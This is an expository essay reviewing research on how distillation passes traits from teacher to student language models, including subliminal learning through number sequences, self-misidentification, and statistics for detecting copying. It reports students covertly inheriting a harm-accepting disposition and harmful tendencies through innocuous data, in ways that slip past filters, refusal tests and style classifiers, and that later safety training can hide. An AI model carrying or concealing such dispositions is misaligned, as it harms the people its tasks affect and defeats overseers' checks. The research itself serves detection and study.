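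On average, agreement about words accounted for 32.1 percent of the variation. The word × model term, which measures how individual models depart from that agreement on particular words, accounted for 16.9 percent. The rest was general tendency and noise. The word × model share ranged from 4.8 percent for how positive a word is to 34.0 percent for how masculine or feminine it is. A model's departures on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own departures on the other scales as from other models' departures.

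So a model has its own pattern, which another model may or may not match. Kriegmair and Wulff used single words without context and one prompt per scale, and they leave open whether the patterns would persist in context or predict other behavior.

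## Which traits does training on another assistant's outputs pass on?

If each model has its own pattern of behavior, a model trained on another's answers might acquire part of that pattern. This is hard to check with commercial assistants because outsiders rarely know what a developer used for training. In a controlled experiment, researchers train a student model on a chosen teacher model's answers and compare it with a control student that had the same training from a different teacher. A consistent difference between the two students must then come from their teachers.

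### Closer in meaning but still distinguishable

In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained student models only on a teacher model's text, which is usually all a competitor can see. The teachers were a Qwen and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters each, and the students were smaller models from the same families. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts, including coding problems, contradictory instructions and medical questions. On 1,000 new prompts, the Qwen student's answers had an average cosine similarity to its teacher's of 0.788 before training and 0.862 afterwards. The Llama student started at 0.814 and reached 0.874.

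Hasan then trained classifiers, called discriminators, to tell whether an answer came from the teacher or the student. A discriminator's advantage is the distance between its accuracy and guessing:

advantage = |accuracy − ½|

A discriminator's advantage is its accuracy minus 0.5. For the best possible discriminator, this is half the total variation distance. Before training, a discriminator built on the small language model DistilBERT could tell the Qwen student from its teacher with 77.8 percent accuracy, an advantage of 0.278. After training, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, an advantage of 0.098. For Llama, the advantage fell from 0.149 to 0.045. The students were much harder to tell from their teachers after training, but the discriminator still did better than chance.

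A second discriminator, built on RoBERTa, was right only 49.9 percent of the time for the trained Llama student. This probably reflects the discriminator's failure to learn rather than perfect imitation, because the DistilBERT discriminator still found a difference. The breakdown by prompt type is also doubtful, because accuracy was exactly 50 percent in 13 of 20 cases, which is what a classifier scores if it always gives the same answer.

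Hasan also had a Llama model pick which of two answers came from the Qwen teacher rather than the student. The model saw each pair in both orders, and Hasan kept only the pairs where it chose the same answer both times. On these pairs, its advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081. The share of pairs it judged consistently also fell, from 64 to 53 percent. If we count the discarded pairs as guesses, the advantage over all pairs fell from about 0.10 to 0.04. The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical explanations, code and answers to garbled prompts.

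More training data increased some kinds of resemblance more than others. As the number of training prompts increased from 500 to 4,000, the Qwen student's cosine similarity to its teacher rose from 0.834 to 0.862, but the share of prompts on which both refused or both answered barely changed, from 86.1 to 87.6 percent.

### A disposition carried by correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a student also picks up how its teacher weighs harm to people against completing a task. They used 22 short scenarios to train two teachers from copies of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm and one less willing. They then tested the models on ManagerBench, where a model must choose between its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided the harm 24.9 percent of the time, the original model 50.6 percent, and the harm-avoiding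 teacher 56.3 percent.

All three teachers then answered the same questions, mostly about science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher could answer correctly, and trained students with other base models on the correct answers. Two of these students avoided harm at the following rates, in percent:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
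|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The gaps between the outer columns are 27.7 and 23.5 points, not much smaller than the 31.4-point gap between the teachers. Granite is an IBM model, so the disposition can pass between models from different developers. A third student, Ministral-8B, shifted in the same directions. Tang and Yen found a weaker effect when they repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers. Those teachers were 26.8 points apart, but the Granite students trained on their answers hardly differed.

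Two other safety tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. On these, the students did not rank consistently by teacher. Tang and Yen infer that distillation passes on the targeted disposition more reliably than it changes safety behavior in general. But the two Qwen teachers had little difference to pass on, since they complied with 5.5 and 5.0 percent of requests on HarmBench and 30.7 and 31.4 percent on SORRY-Bench. Still, testing the students only for refusals would have missed what they inherited.

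Much of the signal came from the roughly 2 percent of positions in the text where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have continued the same answer with different tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random positions made little difference.

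Paraphrasing the answers with another model before training did not remove the gap, and it introduced another shift. When Granite paraphrased the answers for the Qwen student, training on the original teacher's answers raised harm avoidance by 18.6 points, compared with 11.4 for training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers. A student can therefore get its wording from one model and part of its disposition from another, and a style classifier might identify only the source of the wording.

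### Traits that pass through numbers

The training data can be even less related to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a system prompt that made it favor owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that was not in a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. Without any prompt about owls, this student preferred owls much more often than before. The effect, which they call subliminal learning, also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Training on numbers also passed on harmful tendencies, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

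They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. It applies only when the teacher and the student start from the same weights. In that case, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student toward the teacher.

A hypothetical model with only two weights, u and v, shows how training on one task can pass on an unrelated trait. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a number task is u + v, and its preference for owls is 2u. The teacher has u = 1 and v = 0, so its answer is 1 and its preference for owls is 2. Training a student only on the teacher's number answer raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.5. The student's answer then matches the teacher's, and its preference for owls rises from 0 to 1, although it never trained on owls.

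For a more general argument, let d be the small change in weights that produced the teacher, and J the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs. If training penalizes the squared error, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd, and

d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

so the step can't point away from the teacher. The argument fails if the student starts from other weights, because its outputs then depend on its weights in a different way. In the example, such a student might store its liking for owls in a third weight that the number task never changes.

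Even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the theorem does not guarantee that the student picks up all of the teacher's traits. Suppose a model's liking for elephants is u − 2v, where u and v are two of its weights, and the teacher's liking is 1. Training can move the student's weights closer to the teacher's while lowering the student's liking from 0 to −0.5.

### When the effect appears

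van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. In the most striking case, a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, and numbers carried them better than chess moves did. Some preferences were reversed, and Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did.

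Ministral can still inherit other traits, since it was one of the students that picked up an attitude to harm from Qwen's answers. The training method may also matter, even when the teacher and data are the same. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87 percent of the time when training could change each weight matrix in only one direction. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of training passed on the preference strongly.

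In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for which preferences pass on. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a fairly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift. For some animals, including rabbits and frogs, adding this shift to Qwen's activations did not change the model's favourite animal, and neither did training on numbers the teacher generated. This pattern has exceptions, since Feng and colleagues later got preferences for rabbits and frogs to pass on by adjusting the training.

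With too little data, a student model may seem to have inherited the wrong trait. For example, a student whose teacher prefers tigers might lean towards lions. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, used teachers with preferences for 16 different animals and measured which animal each student came to favour more. With 1,000 training examples, the student's preference for its teacher's animal increased more than its preference for any alternative in only 2 of the 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, this happened in 14 cases.

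### From one model family to another

Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the teacher's traits on to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5. Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. These results fit the theorem, but the theorem describes only one condition under which transfer happens and does not rule out transfer under others.

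Later experiments showed that traits can pass between model families through training on number sequences, though usually weakly. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

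Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small base models called Pythia. A student passed their test if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 percent of students passed, with a median gain in probability of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 percent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain in this second group was 61 points, so the effect is usually weak but not always. Swapping the teacher and the student could also change its strength considerably.

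An attitude to harm may have passed so easily from Qwen to Granite because ordinary text can carry faint traces of meaning that any model can pick up, whereas numbers mostly carry patterns peculiar to one model. Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this in answers by a teacher with a hidden preference for Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they used a stricter filter, the students named Catholicism about half as often, although this comparison rests on a single training run. Tang and Yen did not establish whether similar traces explain their result. Training on numbers can sometimes pass traits between families too, and Dong and colleagues passed an assigned name from a Qwen teacher to a Gemma student without using the name in the training data.

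### How much of a trait reaches the student

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex traits than a favourite animal. We can compare their results by calculating how much of the difference between the untrained model and the teacher the student made up:

share = (student − untrained model) / (teacher − untrained model)

In each case, the teacher and student had the same base model, and the training data had nothing to do with the trait. The rates are in percent:

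| Trait | What the student learned from | Untrained | Student | Teacher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 48% |
| Tries to cheat at computer chess | Teacher's probabilities for numbers | 10.9 | 58.3 | about 100 | 53% |
| Answers in French if the question contains a woman's name | Teacher's probabilities for numbers | 0 | 23.5 | 95.5 | 25% |

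The models and training methods differed, so these shares do not rank the traits in general. Even among the three students behind the last row, the share of answers in French ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent. A competitor who sees only text may also pick up less of a trait than the table suggests. With text alone and fifty times as many number sequences, a student answered in French 8.5 percent of the time at the end of training. Letter counting did not transfer between model families. A Nemotron student of the Qwen teacher scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, though Nemotron reached 80.9 percent when trained on letter counting directly.

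In another experiment, by Dubiński and colleagues, a student trained on its teacher's text learned the format of the teacher's answers but not how to get them right. They first trained the teacher to predict the four numbers that a small random neural network would produce for any input. They then trained the student on unrelated text from the teacher, with all digits removed. When asked to make the same predictions, the student gave four numbers in the right format every time, which the untrained model almost never did. But its predictions were slightly worse than always giving the average answer. Only a student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the task. Its predictions accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's.

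A single similarity score can't show which traits a student model picked up and which it didn't. The student in the last experiment would have scored as a perfect copy on format but shown no resemblance on accuracy. Similarly, the small Qwen model trained on Claude's customer-service records came to write much more like Claude, but its choice of tools hardly moved closer to Claude's. An average over many traits would depend on how many easily learned traits it included.

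A missing trait is also weak evidence against distillation. The student that named cats only 3 percent of the time had trained on thousands of its teacher's outputs. Whether a trait shows up also depends on the question. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions.

Later training can hide an inherited trait or remove it. Tang and Yen gave further safety training to the Qwen students of the original and harm-accepting teachers. Training on example answers lowered harm avoidance to about 3 percent in both students, which erased the difference between them. Training on preferences between answers instead raised harm avoidance and left a gap, with the original teacher's student at 52.1 percent and the harm-accepting teacher's student at 39.3 percent. The same preference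 training raised the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher from 28.1 to 65.5 percent. That final score alone could suggest that the student had learned from a cautious teacher. The inherited trait shows only in comparison with the original teacher's student, which reached 72.5 percent after the same training.

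## What does it show when an assistant says it is another company's model?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude when a user asks in English what it is, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. A name seems the easiest to recognize of the traits a model might inherit from another, and people often take a wrong one as proof of copying. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* describes an informal test from December 2024 in which DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers. TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* treats a similar answer as proof that DeepSeek trained on another company's models.

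The same reasoning would imply that Anthropic copied both OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier cases in which Google's Gemini-Pro and Bard, asked in Chinese, claimed to come from the Chinese company Baidu. These cases show that assistants also give wrong names where few people suspect copying, though they don't rule out copying by DeepSeek or Moonshot.

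### How often models give a wrong name

*Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a survey of 102 models from March 2026. More than a third gave another model's name at least once, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 39 percent of its answers. A larger survey from August, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, put eight short questions such as "Who are you?" to 190 models in eight languages, five times each. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once. That sounds worse than it is, because each model had 320 chances to slip. A model that gets its name wrong in only 0.3 percent of its answers would still do so at least once with a probability of

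1 − 0.997³²⁰ = 0.62

The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1 percent of its answers. Across all models, about 8 percent of answers gave a wrong name, because some models did so very often.

Models that often misidentify themselves do so in different ways. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude, a competitor's model, at least 95 percent of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88 percent of its answers, but they belonged to more than a dozen different models, so it seems to have no settled name.

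How often a model misnames itself also depends on the language. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models were always right in Chinese and often wrong in Korean, Russian and Spanish. One possible reason for Opus's errors is that much of the assistant-written text in Chinese comes from DeepSeek, so a model that has learned its own name mainly in English may give the likeliest name for an assistant that writes Chinese. Opus 4.8 also misnamed itself significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own.

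Leading questions produce the least reliable answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes asking models from OpenAI and Google which version of Claude they were. Gemini 2.0 Flash typically accepted the premise and said that Anthropic had trained it. To measure how readily models agree with any suggestion, the August survey also included questions about whether they were Solace, Cobalt or Meridian-4, which are invented names. Among the real names, models accepted "Qwen" most often, and almost none accepted "Mistral" or "Llama".

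Both surveys left out the system prompt, which normally tells an assistant its name. Without one, a model can only answer from what it learned in training, and it may have learned its name badly. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that without a system prompt, the latest Claude and OpenAI models correctly name their family but not their size or version.

### Training on answers that contain no names

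An experiment from July 2026 tested whether a model can learn a name from text that never mentions it. The researchers collected several assistants' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, excluding any question or answer that mentioned AI or a developer. They lightly fine-tuned copies of open models, each on one assistant's answers, by training a small set of added weights. As a control, they trained other copies on answers people had written to the same questions. They then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

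The base model OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6 percent of its answers before any of this training. It did so in 45.5 percent after training on the human answers and in 70.5 percent after training on GPT-4o's answers. The increase was larger for Claude. OLMo called itself Claude in 2.8 percent of its answers after training on the human answers, 52.8 percent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 54.0 percent after training on Sonnet 5's. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

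Repeated answers to the same question tend to match, so the 176 answers per model provide less evidence than 176 independent answers would. If repeated answers always matched, there would in effect be only 22 answers per model, and the rise would be only 1.7 standard errors for GPT but still more than four for Claude. The researchers trained each model only once, so we also don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

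In the human control, OLMo became much more likely to call itself GPT after training on answers that no AI had written. This is partly because it named a model more often (62.5 percent of the time, up from 50 percent), and the name was usually GPT. Training a model to behave like an assistant may be enough to make it identify itself as the assistant mentioned most in its training data.

The researchers attribute the rest of the effect to pretraining on web text, which links a way of writing to a name. That text includes many conversations in which ChatGPT or Claude answers under its own name. If fine-tuning then trains the base model to write like Claude, the name linked to that writing is "Claude". This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Unlike most subliminal learning, the effect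 doesn't depend on shared starting weights, because the student model already learned the link in its own pretraining.

Several results support this explanation. Across nine base models, the effect was larger in those whose training text ended later. Pythia, whose text predates ChatGPT, was the only one that did not call itself GPT significantly more often after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Claude's answers had an effect only on more recent models. The fine-tuned models also tended to name older, better-known members of the teacher's family instead of the actual teacher. OLMo 3's training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, which may be why DeepSeek's answers had so little effect. But such counts are only a rough guide. Before fine-tuning, OLMo called itself GPT about six times as often as it called itself DeepSeek, even though its training text mentions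 ChatGPT about a thousand times as often.

The name a model is given can also affect its style. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was told it was Claude, it used Claude's habit of announcing its honesty, as in "I want to be direct with you", in 42 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 88 percent. But GLM had apparently learned a stereotype of Claude, since it also began to write "I appreciate" in 61 percent of its answers, compared with only 1 percent for Sonnet.

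To test whether style was responsible, the July researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" language, with sentences like "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro" and no formatting. They used the three post-trained models that had reacted most strongly to the original answers. In two of them, the rewriting removed nearly all of the effect. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 points to 28, so something in the content must have influenced it as well. The rewriting changed the author as well as the style, which weakens the test.

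A model can adopt another model's name without adopting its opinions. Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B called itself Claude in 0.6 percent of its answers. Afterwards it did so in 40.3 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for the human control. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model 20 questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics, five times each. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 always hedged. However, the fine-tuning questions were mundane and gave Qwen little occasion to learn Claude's position, and Qwen still didn't call itself Claude most of the time.

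### When the teacher imitates another model

In the July experiment, the model that wrote the answers wrote them in its own style. A follow-up in August 2026 separated author from style by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another. Each teacher imitated each of the other two with two kinds of prompt, one that named the model to imitate and one that gave three examples of its answers without naming it. Fine-tuning three student models on each of the 12 resulting sets of answers produced 36 fine-tunes.

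A student trained on the answers of a Gemini model that imitates Claude writes somewhat more like Claude, but is hardly more likely to call itself Claude. The researchers measured style with a classifier that could tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart 82.1 percent of the time. When the teachers imitated another model, the classifier's score for that model rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points in the teachers' answers and 10.6 points in what the students later wrote. The students' claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. They still claimed to be the model that had actually written the answers, 17.7 points more often than students trained on human text.

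This can be reconciled with the apparently contradictory July result, that students pick up the name from the author's style, because the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still scored the student's writing as more like the real author's than the imitated model's. The name may depend on features of the author's writing that survive imitation and that the classifier misses. Rewriting in caveman language could have removed those features along with the obvious ones.

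The average of 0.3 points also includes students that could hardly have picked up a name from imitated answers, since they didn't pick it up from real ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS barely changed what it called itself after training on real answers from Claude or Gemini. A Qwen base model called itself GPT 25 points less often after training on GPT-4o's real answers than after training on human ones, and nobody has explained why.

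DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When it learned from Gemini imitating Claude, the balance of its claims about which model it was shifted from Gemini towards Claude, by 28.4 points with the named prompt and 15.9 with the anonymous examples. Most of the 36 results come from one training run each. The researchers repeated only the clearest case, Gemini imitating GPT, with two more runs for each student. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT on average, and their claims to be GPT did not rise. The separation of name and style is a promising finding, but it comes from only three teachers and three students and could be peculiar to these models.

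### Names as a test for distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) formally tested how models identify themselves in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. A program asks a model about its developer, location and technology, and keeps varying the prompts that lead to contradictions. A judge model compares the answers with the tested model's official identity. Of the eight models tested, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted their official identities most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models are highly distilled, except Claude, Doubao and Gemini.

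Their own comparison of base models with post-trained versions suggests that the test measures something else. These are the rates at which the models claimed a false identity, in percent:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8 | 8.2 |

Lee and colleagues take this to mean that base models are more distilled. But developers make the post-trained version by training the base model further, which can't reduce the amount of other models' text it has been trained on. Post-training does teach the model its official name. The rates therefore show how thoroughly a developer has taught a model its name, but are weak evidence of where the rest of its training data came from.

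Microsoft's Phi-4 illustrates the same problem. Lee and colleagues describe it as designed for distillation from GPT, yet it mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its developer. In a separate comparison of answers, Phi-4 and GLM-4-Plus both scored 4.045 for similarity to GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 5, although GLM-4-Plus was among the models that misidentified themselves most often and Phi-4 was not.

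Prompts can also push a model to give a false name. Lee and colleagues found a rate of 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3 by the strict count, but 7 percent when they counted only cases in which the model brought up the name itself. They acknowledge that some prompts involve role-play or strongly suggest an answer. *STEMMA* also uses prompts written to confuse models, so its finding that most models are somewhat inconsistent needs the same caution.

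Li and colleagues inferred the opposite. Seven of the 27 models they tested misidentified themselves, but the models' outputs were clearly different from one another, so the researchers concluded that the models had made up the names and that copying was not the cause. Different outputs are good evidence against a company secretly running ChatGPT under its own label, but poor evidence against distillation, because a student model can train on a teacher's answers and still be easy to tell from it. In the July experiment, training on a thousand answers was enough to change the name the model gave for itself.

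### How much a name is worth as evidence

How far a wrong name should change our minds depends on how often it would appear with and without training on the other model's outputs:

odds afterwards = odds before × (rate with such training) / (rate without it)

Suppose someone fine-tuned a copy of OLMo on either Claude's answers or human ones, and we think both equally likely. If the model then calls itself Claude once, OLMo's rates raise the odds that it learned from Claude by a factor of 52.8/2.8, or about 19, which takes the probability from 50 to 95 percent. If the choice was between GPT-4o's answers and human ones, and the model calls itself GPT, the factor is only 70.5/45.5, or about 1.5, and the probability rises from 50 to 61 percent. "I am ChatGPT" is weaker evidence because many models say it by default.

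The Kimi models' consistent claims to be Claude are therefore more suspicious than DeepSeek-V3's claims to be ChatGPT. But we can't apply the factor of 19 to them, because we don't know how often a commercial assistant would call itself Claude without deliberate distillation. That rate has probably risen as Claude's writing has spread on the web. It also depends on which other names a developer has trained its model not to use. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* cites tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which Kimi K3's hidden reasoning mentioned avoiding the claim that OpenAI made it three times as often as it mentioned avoiding the same claim about Anthropic. If Moonshot trained K3 not to call itself ChatGPT, "Claude" could be the next most likely name. Greenblatt also found that most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing of the question.

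Even when a model calls itself Claude because it was trained on Claude's answers, we can't infer from the name how many answers were used or how the developer got them. Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other laboratories of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, but a model could learn the name from a thousand answers in a public dataset. Access records and comparisons with suitable control models are better evidence of distillation.

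A correct name is weak evidence that a developer did not copy another model, because the developer can replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training data or add examples that state the right one. Some of the ten post-trained models in the July experiment, including Nvidia's Nemotron models, hardly changed what they called themselves after training on another assistant's answers. On July 17, 2026, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers to a direct question. Three days later, it did so in none of 40 answers, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

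## How can inherited traits be told from independent convergence?

A developer can quickly correct an assistant that misidentifies itself, so anyone who suspects copying has to look at traits that are harder to edit, such as habits of phrasing or reasoning. But two assistants can share such a trait for many reasons, and most tests rule out only some of them.

### Where a shared trait can come from

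Suppose assistants A and B have the same odd habit. B's developer may have trained it on A's outputs, or the reverse. Release dates sometimes rule out one direction, since a model can't learn from outputs that didn't yet exist.

Both may instead have learned the habit from a third model. This can easily happen, because developers now use other companies' models throughout training. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used public documentation to trace the models and datasets behind four releases, including OLMo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They found 350 links through the generation, filtering or other processing of training data, and only 28 through inherited weights. A few models were used repeatedly to generate, filter or judge data, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (70 times), DeepSeek-R1 (43) and GPT-4.1 (32).

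Even developers may not know every model that contributed to their training data. The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, attributes the assistant's training data to OpenAI models. But Adhikesaven and colleagues found that some of the data came from a tool called ScholarQA, which uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. They could trace only the links between models that developers had documented, so the real number is probably higher.

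A third model can also shape an assistant without writing any of its training text. During OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B judged answers when there was no correct answer to check against. If two developers use the same judge, both assistants may learn to answer in the way that judge scores highest.

Two assistants can also resemble each other without either developer deliberately using another model. Both developers may have trained on web pages that contain assistants' writing. They may want similar qualities in an assistant, or hire the same firms to write and rate example answers. The task may also leave little choice, as when an agent has to call the cancellation tool to succeed.

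Finally, a tester may be measuring the wrong model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed its customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. It alleges that DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from coding tools. If so, testers of these services might have found a strong resemblance to Claude because Claude wrote some of the answers. Testers can avoid this problem by running a model's published weights on their own computers.

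### What a rare trait is worth as evidence

The reasoning about wrong names applies to any trait. If B has a trait of A's, we multiply the odds that B learned from A by a factor called the likelihood ratio: the rate of the trait among models that learned from A, divided by its rate among models that did not. Since no rate can exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 1 divided by the share of unrelated models that have the trait. The last column of this table shows what a match can do to an initial probability of 1 percent:

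| Unrelated models with the trait | Largest possible factor | Probability that B learned from A, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 2% | 50 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

If models A and B both give an answer like "oak", which made up 95 percent of the trees named in the One-Word Census, that is almost no evidence that B learned from A. A shared trait that only 2 percent of unrelated models have can raise the odds from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 percent, so it is still more likely that B did not learn from A.

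The actual factor is usually smaller, because students pick up only some of a teacher's traits. If only half of A's students would acquire this one, the factor is 25 and the probability is 20 percent. The share of unrelated models with the trait is also hard to estimate. If 2 models out of 100 have it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent, so the largest possible factor could be anywhere from 14 to about 400. Some of the supposedly unrelated models may also have learned from A.

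How the investigator found the trait also matters. Someone who compares A and B on 100 independent traits, each with a rate of 2 percent, should expect two matches by chance. The factor of 50 therefore applies to a trait chosen in advance, not to the best match out of a hundred. An investigator who reports matches should also count the traits that don't match. If half of A's students would acquire a trait and B lacks it, the odds of inheritance are multiplied by 0.5/0.98, which roughly halves them.

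### Why the factors can't simply be multiplied

If two traits are independent and each occurs in 2 percent of unrelated models, finding both in two models multiplies the odds of inheritance by 2,500 (50 times 50), which would raise a probability of 1 percent to 96 percent. Traits of character are rarely independent, though. Claude and Kimi-K2 both respond to progress with "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", but any model with an enthusiastic manner might well use both words.

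Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of unrelated models often write "Excellent!" and that half of these also often write "Perfect!". The share that does both is

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

so the two words together are worth a factor of at most 100, which raises 1 percent to 50 percent. The second word has only doubled the odds. A long list of shared phrases may therefore be worth little more than one phrase, if they all come from the same manner.

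The calculation so far also lumps together all the ways B could have the trait without learning from A. Suppose instead that we start with a 1 percent probability that B learned from A, 3 percent that both learned from a third model that has the trait, and 96 percent that neither happened. If a student always acquires the trait and 2 percent of other models have it anyway, a match changes these probabilities to 17, 51 and 32 percent. The match is good evidence that the trait has a common source, but the source could still be either A or the third model. To tell which, an investigator needs traits that A has and the third model lacks.

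### Recognizing a teacher by its grammar

Another approach is to take a known student model and try to identify which of several candidates taught it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The tasks included summarizing articles, answering questions and following instructions.

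Measuring how similar the student's texts were to each candidate teacher's hardly helped identify the real teacher. A classifier given only a similarity score had an average AUC of about 0.52. AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Film-review summaries by Gemma's own student were also much harder for Gemma to predict than the other students' summaries, although one might expect a teacher to predict its own student's writing easily.

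Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("a moving story about"). A simple classifier that learned which patterns each teacher tended to use identified the student's teacher 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A student can apparently pick up its teacher's sentence structure even when its topics and wording differ.

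Grammar has only a modest advantage over vocabulary. A classifier that used sequences of one to four words was right 44 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 71 percent for the one based on grammar, and it did slightly better on the instruction-following data. Words therefore also contain information about the teacher, but a single similarity score loses most of it. Even the grammar classifier's accuracy is far too low to support an accusation, especially since the method always names one of its candidates.

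### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Some of a student model's resemblance to a teacher may predate the suspected training. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference, and measures which candidate teacher it has moved towards.

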